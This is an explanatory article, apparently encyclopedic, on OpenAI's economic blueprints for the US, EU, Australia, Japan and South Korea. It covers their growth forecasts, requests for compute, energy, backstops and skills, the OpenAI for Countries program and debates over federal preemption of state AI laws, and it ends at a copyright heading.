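# OpenAI's national economic blueprints and its country partnerships

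## What the blueprints are and who they address

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, publishes policy papers that it calls economic blueprints. Each addresses one national government or the European Union (EU), and contains a forecast of what artificial intelligence (AI) could add to the economy and recommendations for achieving that growth. The first, published in January 2025, addressed the United States. Over the following year OpenAI wrote blueprints for the EU, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and then a second one for the EU.

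A blueprint is nonbinding advice from a company that stands to earn money if the government takes it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents, lists the US paper, *AI in America*, as a private company's text that applies mainly to government. Since May 2025 OpenAI has also run OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments partnerships on data centers, ChatGPT access, education and start-ups. A government that followed a blueprint's advice would want much of what the program offers.

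Several technical terms recur throughout the papers. Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Training is building a model by exposing it to huge amounts of data, and inference is using the finished model to answer people's questions. *AI in Australia* (2025) compares the two in a table. A training run takes days or weeks and enormous amounts of electricity, but it can happen in a few giant data centers far from any customer. Inference has to deliver answers in close to real time, so companies spread it over dozens of smaller sites near users. A country can therefore host a lot of inference without anyone training a model there. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. *AI in America*, the US edition, narrows the term to the large language models (systems such as the one behind ChatGPT) that lead on capability benchmarks.

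### The editions

| Date | Addressee | Co-author | Organizing idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | United States | None named | Nationwide rules and a large build-out of infrastructure, as once for the car |
| April 2025 | European Union | None named | Four principles: foundations such as chips and energy, simpler rules, wide adoption, responsible development |
| 30 June 2025 | Australia | Mandala Partners | A ten-point action plan |
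| 22 October 2025 | Japan | None named | Three pillars: inclusive access, infrastructure, education |
| 23 October 2025 | South Korea | None named | A "dual-track" strategy |
| 28 January 2026 | European Union (2.0) | None named | Closing the "capability overhang" |

OpenAI's announcement of the first EU edition is undated, but Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI lays out its grand AI blueprint for Europe*, puts the release in the week of 8 April. The Australian paper has "July 2025" on its cover, although OpenAI posted it on 30 June, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI wants to make Australia an AI powerhouse* (2025). Mandala, a Canberra-based economics and policy consultancy, co-wrote the Australian paper, and several of its charts credit Mandala's analysis.

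OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) proposes a "dual track" for a government that wants AI of its own. OpenAI accepts that Korea should keep developing domestic models, especially where national security is at stake. It also says Korean businesses should adopt frontier models from foreign developers, including OpenAI, in fields such as healthcare, education and support for small firms. OpenAI argues that this second track would help the first, because Korean companies would learn how to run data centers and deploy models at scale.

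The theme of OpenAI's second European paper, *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), is "capability overhang", the company's name for the gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for. The paper measures this gap by "thinking capabilities", a proxy based on how much reasoning the model does in response to a user's requests. By this measure, a power user, at the 95th percentile, uses about seven times as much thinking capability as the typical user. The paper compares EU countries using data on subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of ChatGPT. This keeps the level of access equal but leaves out everyone who uses another company's models, so a country could appear to be behind merely because its professionals prefer a competitor.

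OpenAI has also made smaller revisions to the series and published related papers. Its November 2024 infrastructure blueprint for the US had already proposed special zones with faster permits and a federal commitment to buy power from costly energy projects, OODAloop reported. On 20 February 2025, OpenAI added proposals on workforce training to the US edition. Some papers on single topics are also called blueprints, such as the Workforce Blueprint, which OpenAI promoted in its newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025).

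In 2026 OpenAI also gave governments advice under other titles. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which Outlook Business covered in *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*, includes ideas for a public wealth fund and shorter working weeks. South Korea got a separate Cyber Action Plan. According to Bizhankook, it has tracks through which ministries and private companies in key industries can use OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities. Unlike the blueprints, neither document is a national growth plan.

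### Who writes them, and why

The papers come from OpenAI's policy staff. Chris Lehane, who leads that staff, signed the forewords to the US, South Korean and second EU editions, first as vice president and later as chief global affairs officer. Sandy Kunvatanagarn, head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, signed the Australian foreword. Kazuya Okubo, head of policy and partnerships, signed OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025).

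OpenAI explains this work in political terms. In the US foreword, Lehane writes that AI is too powerful to let autocrats lead and shape it, and that acting now would let Americans share in the prosperity. In OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025), which has a foreword on Europe, he argues that the US and its allies should use the global demand for AI infrastructure to spread AI built on democratic principles before China's version takes hold.

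OpenAI also has a plainer commercial reason to address governments. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), expansion abroad is one key to making the company's massive investments pay off. Data centers need land, permits and power. Selling frontier models abroad requires export rules that allow it, and differing local laws make every product more expensive to launch. Governments control all of this and are also customers. Several of the recommendations, such as faster government purchasing of AI and wider use of it in schools, would enlarge the market for ChatGPT.

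The way OpenAI released the papers fits this reading. Mumbrella's *OpenAI calls on Canberra for tax breaks in AI economic blueprint* reported that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, met policymakers in Canberra shortly before the Australian edition came out. OpenAI had a large delegation in the country that week, and a Capital Brief journalist thought the visit looked like "a quite forthright lobbying campaign". Later in 2025, Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia* reported that the company had hired local lobbyists. Lehane presented the Korean paper in person at a press briefing in Seoul, which Asia Business Daily covered in *Chris Lehane, OpenAI Chief Global Affairs Officer, Holds Media Briefing*.

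Competition gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* says the biggest risk to the dominance of US firms is that frontier models become a commodity, a possibility raised by the success of the Chinese application DeepSeek. If models become interchangeable, a long-term relationship with a government is worth more than a lead on a benchmark, because a ministry that has trained its teachers on one company's product will be reluctant to switch.

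None of this makes the democratic argument insincere, but even people who follow AI closely have ridiculed it. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Do you hear yourselves?" to an OpenAI executive's post that called AI "the ultimate race" and presented the US blueprint as the plan for winning it.

### A common pattern

A typical edition opens with a flattering story about the country and gives a figure for the money at stake, which the next section examines. It then makes recommendations to the government, interspersed with examples of OpenAI's products in use. The company usually calls the blueprint a "living document" that it will update.

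The blueprints make part of their case through national stories, and the US edition has the most elaborate one, about the car. Lehane writes that Europeans invented the car but Britain stunted the new industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag and limited vehicles to four miles per hour. American officials instead built better roads and, in time, a national highway system, and the country became the center of the world's car industry. He concludes that Washington should likewise clear the way for AI with one set of national rules in place of many state ones. The history is a little loose, since Parliament passed the Act for steam-driven road locomotives, two decades before Karl Benz patented a petrol car.

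For Japan, OpenAI chose the Meiji Restoration, the upheaval of 1868 after which a feudal society became an industrial power, and the economic miracle that followed the Second World War. Unlike the American story, this one includes no example of foolish regulation. OpenAI argues that Japan's leaders transformed the country before and can do so again, and it praises the existing AI Promotion Act and copyright rules as attractive to developers. OpenAI uses the American story to support a request to remove rules, but it asks Japan to keep its current rules and invest more boldly.

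The other editions contain less history. In the Australian one, OpenAI describes how farming, mining and banking became competitive by adopting new technology, and mentions rooftop solar and digital payments as more recent successes. When it announced the first EU edition, OpenAI cited Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on the complexity of European regulation. The South Korean paper has no long historical account and no "living document" label. The closest it comes to a precedent is the country's record of exporting nuclear power plants and smart cities, which OpenAI thinks Korea could repeat with a packaged "AI nation" product.

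Other passages are reused from one country to the next. The American and Australian forewords both call the opportunity "too compelling to forfeit". The EU and Australian papers each propose a "Youth Digital Agency", in which young people would help design AI applications. The American and European papers list the same keys to winning: chips, data, energy and talent. However, the US paper describes a race that America "can and must win", while the European one says Europe "can and must compete". China gets less attention outside the US. The US paper repeatedly describes the Chinese Communist Party as the rival that will collect the investment if America does not. The Japanese edition mentions China once, as the home of competing financial institutions.

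The product examples vary in how much they prove. The Australian paper has three boxed cases, on the drug maker Moderna, the design company Canva and the translation office of the state of Minnesota, and none includes a measured gain in productivity. The Korean paper has firmer evidence from Penda Health, a clinic operator in Kenya, where clinicians using an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Many of the Japanese examples are not chatbots. Saitama City, for instance, used matching software to cut the work of allocating nursery places from about 1,500 hours to less than one. Such cases show that public offices can gain from automation, but not that they need a frontier model.

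### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched the program on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data center project it had announced in January with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate's planned cost in the US was up to $500 billion. Lehane traced the idea for the program to the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, where several governments had expressed interest in a Stargate of their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

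At launch, OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centers on their own soil, which would keep their data at home, and to provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It would also keep improving the security of its models and work with each country to raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. The first goal was ten projects with individual countries or regions.

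Ten days later OpenAI linked a short paper on security to the launch page. It gives three principles behind the program: to extend and maintain "our technology leadership", to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The Australian Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* (2025), which summarized these principles for the finance minister that September, includes "US technology leadership" in the first. At the launch OpenAI had spoken of partners investing in the "global Stargate Project", but in the security paper partners commit to expanding Stargate in the United States.

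The offer is addressed to foreign governments, but all three principles concern American strength, which makes sense because the US government has to approve it. The government controls exports of advanced technology, and Axios reported that OpenAI would work closely with it to determine where the company's technology could go. OpenAI says in the security paper that it is in contact with the bodies that oversee export controls. Nobody gets access to OpenAI's models or systems without its direct approval, and the company reviews the risks before deploying each new model, since some may be too dangerous for certain locations. A partner country therefore hosts the hardware, but OpenAI and the US government retain a say over what runs on it.

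Much of this had a precedent in the US blueprint. Lehane described it in January 2025 as "a place to begin with allies around the world", almost four months before OpenAI for Countries existed. The blueprint proposed a Compact for AI, under which allied countries would get easier access to capital and supply chains for AI infrastructure and agree to common security standards. The compact would have been between governments, whereas in OpenAI for Countries the company deals with each government directly, with the US government in a secondary role. OpenAI published the American and the first European edition before the program existed, which matters for any claim that the blueprints led to partnerships.

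By 2026 the program's emphasis had moved from buildings to users, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister, had become its head. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) described its purpose as getting AI and its gains to more people, and announced new work on education, health, skills certificates, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up accelerators. A week later, OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) introduced both the second European blueprint and OpenAI for Europe, a regional version of the program, so this time the policy advice and the offer of partnership came out on the same day.

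## Growth forecasts and requests for compute, energy, public money and skills

The blueprints ask governments for faster permits, public money and training programs, and OpenAI supports these requests with forecasts of economic growth. OpenAI took most of the forecasts from banks, research institutes and industry groups. The original studies for Australia and South Korea give ranges, and OpenAI used the highest figure in each.

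### Where the growth figures come from

The Australian figure is the easiest to trace. OpenAI puts AI's contribution at A$115 billion a year by 2030: A$80 billion from higher productivity, A$25 billion from better quality, A$6 billion from new businesses and A$4 billion from new jobs. These figures come from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), a report by Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies.

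Microsoft and the Tech Council used a database of the tasks in each occupation to estimate that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) could automate 22% of working hours and assist with another 22%. They then estimated how much of this potential Australians would use by 2030, based on how the internet spread. The third column below shows their adoption rate multiplied by the 44% of hours that AI could affect.

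| Scenario for 2030 | Share of the potential in use | Share of all working hours | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 13% | 5.7% | A$45 billion |
| Medium adoption | 21% | 9.2% | A$75 billion |
| Fast adoption | 33% | 14.5% | A$115 billion |

OpenAI reports only the last row, as what AI "is forecast to contribute". Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030* at least makes its figure conditional on faster adoption. In the study itself, Microsoft and the Tech Council call the projections a guide to the potential benefit "rather than a definitive forecast", and add that the full gains depend on total employment holding steady. They compared their results with those of a second method from the economic literature and found them similar, but the Tech Council told a New South Wales parliamentary committee in 2024 that the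 research had not been peer reviewed.

Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, criticized the blueprint in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). He called the evidence thin. For example, OpenAI blames Australia's productivity gap with the US on low investment in digital technology without considering differences in industry or regulation. His main objection concerns speed. He writes that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it accounts for less than 5% of work hours and has raised labor productivity by less than 1%. The slow scenario would put Australia at roughly that level in 2030. The US figures don't rule out the fast scenario, but it would require use at work to roughly triple in five years.

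Most of the A$115 billion depends on organizations such as hospitals and banks reorganizing their work, which may take years. In the blueprint, OpenAI accepts that technologies usually take decades to spread, but replies that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. This is only a partial answer, because a person can open an account in a minute.

In October 2025 OpenAI funded another forecast for Australia, with a higher total of up to A$142 billion a year by 2030. According to Information Age, A$112 billion of this would come from wider use of AI, A$18 billion from a domestic AI industry and A$11 billion from exports. The forecast's steering committee included three data center companies (AirTrunk, NextDC and CDC) and the professional society that publishes Information Age.

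For Japan, OpenAI cites a Mizuho Research & Technologies estimate that full use of AI would bring a cumulative gain of ¥140 trillion, and a Daiwa Institute of Research estimate that generative AI alone could raise real GDP by 16.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that the methods differ but says the two analyses "reached the same conclusion". However, the first figure adds up extra output over several years, while the second compares the size of the economy with and without AI. If AI added ¥14 trillion a year for ten years, the cumulative gain would be ¥140 trillion, but Japan's economy, worth roughly ¥600 trillion, would be only a little over 2% larger in any one year. OpenAI also compares the ¥140 trillion with South Korea's GDP, which is a single year's output. Its text gives no end date for either estimate.

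In the Japanese paper's evidence from individual companies, firms that use AI are 8.8% more productive than those that do not, but this may be because well-run firms are quicker to buy AI.

For Korea, OpenAI cites a projection by the central bank, the Bank of Korea, that AI could raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by 3.2% and "GDP growth by 12.6% at most". "At most" is a fair caveat, since the bank's range for GDP starts at 4.2%, but "growth" is misleading. The bank estimated how much larger the economy could eventually become, and OpenAI presents this alongside an annual growth rate of about 2% as if the two were comparable.

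The US edition has no GDP forecast. OpenAI relies instead on an estimated $175 billion in global funds waiting for AI projects, which it says will go to projects backed by China if America does not attract them. Eight days after the blueprint came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, with a planned cost of up to almost three times that sum. Investors evidently planned this spending without waiting for the recommended policies.

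### What the capability overhang measures

In its second European paper, OpenAI bases its argument more on how people use ChatGPT now than on future GDP. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) explains the method, which is to count how many reasoning tokens the median ChatGPT Plus subscriber uses in each country. Reasoning tokens are the words or parts of words that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers.

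Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as much reasoning per person as the lagging ones, a smaller gap than the sevenfold one between power users and typical subscribers. The EU average is 17% above the average for the rest of the world, and the EU country with the highest use per person is about 40% above the one with the lowest.

These results give little reason for alarm about Europe. Most member states are above the global average, though nine are below it, and the gap within the EU is far smaller than the gap worldwide. OpenAI also doesn't place any EU country firmly in the group with few users and shallow use.

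Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam top the world ranking, which shows how far one company's subscribers can differ from the wider population. A likely reason, which OpenAI gives in its note on method, is that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually intensive users. OpenAI also calls the comparison between typical and power users an "imperfect proxy". Part of the sevenfold gap is because power users send more messages; per message, the gap is a little under threefold.

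heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* raises a further objection: besides leaving out rival models, the figures do not show that heavier use causes higher productivity. OpenAI points out that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users have never tried data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyze. What the numbers can show is narrower and still useful: people with the same subscription use it very differently. A training program could use such data to find out which features its participants ignore. A finance ministry could not use them to estimate lost GDP.

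### Requests for compute, energy and money

The requests vary more than the forecasts do. The table leaves out regulation and copyright, which a later section covers.

| Edition | Compute | Energy | Public money | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | AI Economic Zones with faster permits; shared computing for researchers | More transmission lines; new nuclear and other sources | Federal backstops; higher spending on power and data networks | National AI education strategy |
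| EU, first | At least 300% more capacity by 2030, aimed at inference | One of four "foundations", with chips, data and talent | €1 billion fund for pilot projects | Train 100 million people by 2030 |
| Australia | Single approval process; shared computing for researchers | Support for storage and transmission | Backstops; tax incentives and grants for businesses adopting AI | Training for workers and managers; AI in the curriculum |
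| Japan | Data centers as a national project | Renewable power built alongside data centers | Subsidies and tax incentives for rural data center hubs | AI in schools; retraining for all ages |
| South Korea | More data centers; affordable access to frontier AI | No specific request | Incentives for small firms; subsidies for rural schools | Teacher academy; pilot schools |
| EU, second | Wider access to compute, with help in using it | Energy policy in line with AI plans | Vouchers for small firms and non-profits | Learning account for every worker |

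The first EU target, a 300% increase in capacity, means reaching four times the starting level. OpenAI does not say in its announcement which year's capacity is the starting point. It wants the new capacity to be close to users and designed for inference, to complement the EU's AI factories, which concentrate on training. This suits a company that has already trained its models elsewhere and needs somewhere to run them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* makes that criticism in its headline. European companies would also get faster responses from these data centers, provided the operators rented capacity to OpenAI's competitors too.

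OpenAI's blueprint for Australia cites a projection by Mandala, its co-author, that data center capacity will grow from 1,350 megawatts to 3,100 by 2030, bringing in up to A$26 billion of investment and adding 8,300 jobs in data center operations. That is about A$3 million of investment per permanent job, which makes employment a poor reason to subsidize the buildings. Several companies had already planned major projects, so the growth did not depend on the blueprint's policies.

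In its Japan blueprint, OpenAI asks the government to steer data centers toward regions rich in renewable energy. The government had largely decided to do this for power-hungry businesses under its GX2040 Vision, a plan for cutting emissions while supporting industry. OpenAI proposes paying for part of this with the government's existing "transition" bonds. Putting a data center next to its power supply can save on transmission lines, and OpenAI also presents the policy as help for rural regions.

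### Backstops and the dispute over them

OpenAI requests the same financial instruments in almost the same words in its US and Australian editions. It asked Washington for "offtake purchase commitments and credit enhancements", arguing that private markets alone may not pay for all the infrastructure AI needs. The Australian edition lists "offtake guarantees, credit enhancements". Either instrument can cost a government nothing for years before requiring a large payment all at once.

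In a hypothetical example, a company wants to build a $100 million power plant for a data center. It expects to sell 200,000 megawatt-hours a year at $60 each, for $12 million in revenue. Under a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy any unsold power at $60. If the data center closes and the market price drops to $35, the company still collects $12 million a year, but the government loses $5 million a year buying the power at $60 and reselling it at $35.

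A credit enhancement protects the lender. Suppose a bank lends a company $80 million for a plant and charges 9% interest because it fears a default. If the government guarantees the loan, the bank might accept 5%, which saves the company $3.2 million in the first year. If the company fails and the plant sells for only $30 million, taxpayers owe the bank the other $50 million. If the company succeeds, taxpayers pay nothing, but the owners keep the profit unless the government charged a fee or took a share. The case for such support is strongest for things like power lines, which stay useful even if an AI company goes bankrupt.

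In a letter to the White House science office dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) made a similar case on grounds of rivalry with China. It wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US just 51, or 12% as much. It asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment. It also proposed loans and loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand.

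At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the government could help finance the company's chips and used the word "backstop". She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded on 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the company had or wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

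Read narrowly, the denial is consistent with the letter, in which OpenAI asked for a tax credit for data centers and guarantees for manufacturers. It is harder to reconcile with the blueprints. In the January blueprint, OpenAI itself used the phrase "federal backstops" and gave the energy sources that power AI data centers as an example of what the money would build. In the Australian edition, it asked for backstops for "AI infrastructure" in general, which includes data centers. A guarantee to a developer that builds for OpenAI would also help OpenAI, even if the contract did not name the company.

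OpenAI's first blueprint after the November dispute was the second EU edition, published in January 2026. It does not request purchase guarantees or credit enhancements, but it does ask for "strong public-private partnerships" and support in putting new capacity to use. The omission may reflect caution after the dispute, but the announcement of the first EU edition had not mentioned backstops either.

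### Skills and schools

Every edition includes proposals for training, which costs far less than power plants. In the original US paper, OpenAI called for a nationwide education strategy and funding for AI literacy in school districts. The February 2025 update added workforce proposals. OpenAI also wanted the government to require AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of compute. It suggested that Kansas, for instance, could set up a center for AI in agriculture.

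The European targets are larger. In the first edition, OpenAI proposed training 100 million people, more than a fifth of the EU's population, through free online courses in every official language. In the second, it dropped the headcount and proposed giving each worker an account with an annual credit to spend on approved AI courses. The EU would also certify AI skills so that employers everywhere recognized them. By then OpenAI had launched its own certificates, including one called ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, so whoever approves the courses would decide whether workers could spend public credits on learning to use OpenAI's product.

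OpenAI's advice on schools has the weakest evidence. It tells Australians that their results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, have declined for two decades and that AI offers "a powerful way to help reverse this". In *We Will Not Let OpenAI Write Our Education Policy*, the educator Leon Furze replies that there is no evidence for this and that Australia climbed back up in 2022. Gal worries that students who routinely turn to AI will skip the effort that builds critical thinking, though he sees value in tools that help teachers find gaps in what a class has learned. In the Japanese edition, OpenAI acknowledges the concern that overdependence on AI may weaken students' thinking, and advises students to check the model's answers.

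South Korea had already tried a version of the policy when its government introduced AI digital textbooks, but few schools used them much and they became supplementary material. OpenAI describes this in the Korean blueprint and partly blames changes of government, so it proposes a bipartisan committee to certify classroom tools. The committee could make policy more stable, but that alone would not make the software teach better.

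### Who gains from the advice

Much of this advice would create customers for OpenAI. heise online suggests that a company could become too big to fail if enough governments depend on it.

The Korean edition supports the objection best. When OpenAI recommends affordable access to high-performance computing, its example is an "enterprise version of frontier AI", which fits ChatGPT Enterprise. It also wants local governments to sign memoranda of understanding with frontier model providers, and small firms to receive incentives to adopt generative AI. Each of these policies would lower the cost of finding or serving customers.

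Other requests would help a country regardless of whose AI it bought. Transmission lines and energy storage serve every user of the grid, and a requirement to give universities compute would cost OpenAI money. In the Australian paper, OpenAI also promotes open-weight models, which government agencies can run on their own machines, making them less dependent on the supplier.

There is also some evidence of public benefit. In a Pennsylvania trial, public servants using ChatGPT saved over an hour a day on routine tasks, and the Kenyan clinics described in the Korean paper made fewer errors. Taxpayers benefit from the saved time only if the office uses it well, but these gains are real, and they are no smaller if OpenAI also profits from them.

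How much of the gain a country keeps will depend largely on how it buys AI. Gal, writing for the University of Sydney, recommends that Australia keep several data center suppliers so that it has more bargaining power over prices, green energy and local jobs. OpenAI tells Korea to plan for the risk of "overdependence" but does not recommend requiring a second supplier. The vouchers in the second EU edition raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Dependence on one supplier would be much less of a concern if a bakery could spend its voucher on any company's AI, but OpenAI does not specify whose tools the vouchers would cover.

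## Requests on regulation, copyright and sovereignty

OpenAI's advice to governments on AI law depends on what each has already enacted. The United States had no general AI law in January 2025, so OpenAI could propose one from scratch. The EU already had the AI Act, a binding law with fines, and OpenAI asks the EU to simplify its rules. Japan's existing rules suit OpenAI, which advises the government to keep them.

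### The exchange offered to Washington

In the US blueprint, OpenAI proposes a trade between AI developers and the federal government:

1. The government opens a voluntary route for companies that build large language models to work with its national security experts.
2. A company that joins helps to define the tests, submits its models to them and exchanges information about safeguards. The risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The government could also share threat briefings and give companies access to classified computers for testing.
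3. In return, the company no longer has to follow state laws on the risks that those national security agencies handle.

The third step is preemption, in which federal law replaces state laws. OpenAI repeated the offer in its March 2025 advice to the White House. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said part of the incentive to join should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be worse than the federal version. According to Fortune (2025), the framework would give companies a single "front door" to the government, perhaps run by a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the Biden administration set up. The framework would set no rules of its own.

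Fortune reported 741 pending state AI bills and cited overlapping bills on AI discrimination in Texas and California as an example of the burden. Read literally, OpenAI's proposed exchange would leave those bills alone, because national security agencies do not deal with discrimination. But OpenAI also says in the blueprint that AI rules should apply nationwide, and it mostly asks states to experiment with AI in areas such as education and healthcare. It is therefore unclear who would regulate a hiring tool, for example.

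Companies would join the federal program to escape state laws. That incentive would disappear if Congress barred states from regulating frontier models, because every developer would then be exempt without joining.

OpenAI's proposal does not require a license to train or release a powerful model, set a test that a model must pass, or cover what happens if the government's experts conclude that a model is dangerous. OpenAI is more definite about its customers' responsibilities. It writes that developers and users "are the ones behind the wheel" and that users should be responsible for the effects of what they do with AI.

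Altman had earlier asked for much more regulation. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also suggested independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before release. Two years later, at another Senate hearing, he agreed that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". The blueprint, published between the two hearings, is much closer to his later position.

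### Preemption since the blueprint

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the ban did not include a testing program. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Before the order was issued, the National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had conceded this when it told the government that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

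In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) also asked California directly to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company proposed this use of European rules seven months after warning Washington about a patchwork of state and international regulation.

By 2026 the states had become part of OpenAI's plan for regulation. California, New York and Illinois had all advanced similar legislation on frontier models, and Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that states could create a national standard in practice by copying one another, which he calls "reverse federalism". He wants them to copy provisions for published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Federal experts would continue to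 handle national security risks and highly technical reviews.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, goes further than the company's earlier offer to Washington by proposing mandatory evaluation of the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, would carry out the evaluations. The proposal would still preempt state laws on the same risks. But CAISI would only recommend changes, "not ... approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

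The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed each provision of this plan. It noted that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for an evaluation, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff. The institute worries more that Congress could preempt state laws first, leaving no working rules at either level for years. Preemption takes one vote, but there is still no agreed way to measure several of the risks that CAISI would test for. This timing problem seems the most serious objection to the plan, and lawmakers could address it by delaying preemption until the federal tests exist.

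Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill the same week. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

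In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published any text.

| Proposal | Testing before release | Can the government block a release? |
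|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Required | Yes, through the license |
| OpenAI's US blueprint, January 2025 | Voluntary | No |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | No |
| OpenAI's federal framework, June 2026 | Required | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Required | Yes, and it can reverse one |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation | Yes, but the company can go to court |

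The policy in force is the closest to OpenAI's original request. Trump's order gives the government early access to the most cyber-capable models if companies agree, but no authority over their launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. OpenAI therefore got the voluntary arrangement it had requested, but not the preemption that was supposed to come with it. The Senate bill would provide preemption but also give the government a veto, which OpenAI had stopped offering.

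### Europe, Korea, Japan and Australia

OpenAI wants a single national AI law from Congress. The EU already has one for its whole territory, the AI Act, but OpenAI complains that it overlaps with the EU's other digital laws. When it announced the first European edition, OpenAI asked the EU to simplify its digital rules, drop redundant proposals and harmonize the rest. In the second edition, OpenAI proposes a one-year mission to align "all definitions, taxonomies and thresholds" in existing digital regulation.

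Common definitions would save companies some legal work, but common thresholds would make little sense because the existing ones measure different things. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while the Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

OpenAI also calls simplification efforts such as the Digital Omnibus "essential". The European Commission had already proposed this package in November 2025, two months before the blueprint. Part of it would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by up to 16 months.

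To show good faith, OpenAI points to its signature of the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, and says it was the first US developer to sign. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. In the American exchange, by contrast, a company that volunteered would have fewer laws to obey.

The firm requirements that OpenAI does ask Europe to impose resemble its own practice. It wants companies to have to show that their protections for children work, and it prefers software that estimates a user's age, which ChatGPT already uses, to compulsory identity checks. It also wants national AI safety institutes to recognize one another's tests. In the US edition, it had asked Washington to get American standards respected abroad. If both requests were met, a model tested in the US might not need testing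 again in Europe.

OpenAI tells South Korea that the country has passed more AI-related laws than any other, but that its rules, especially on data protection, are scattered across many statutes and change with each government's priorities. It recommends definitions that match international ones, clearer guidance on sharing data, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules. It does not ask Korea to abandon the AI Basic Act, the country's first major AI law. The Act took effect in January 2026, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

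Japan's AI Promotion Act, which OpenAI praises, has no penalties for companies and relies on guidance and cooperation. In the Australian edition, OpenAI recommends drawing on Japan and Singapore when shaping rules for the region. One row of its policy table is about the "need for clearer, common-sense rules", but it lists no rules, only a stronger National AI Centre and plans for AI adoption in particular industries. In December 2025 Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely mainly on existing laws. OpenAI can claim little credit for this, since the government's Productivity Commission had recommended pausing the guardrails that August.

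### Copyright

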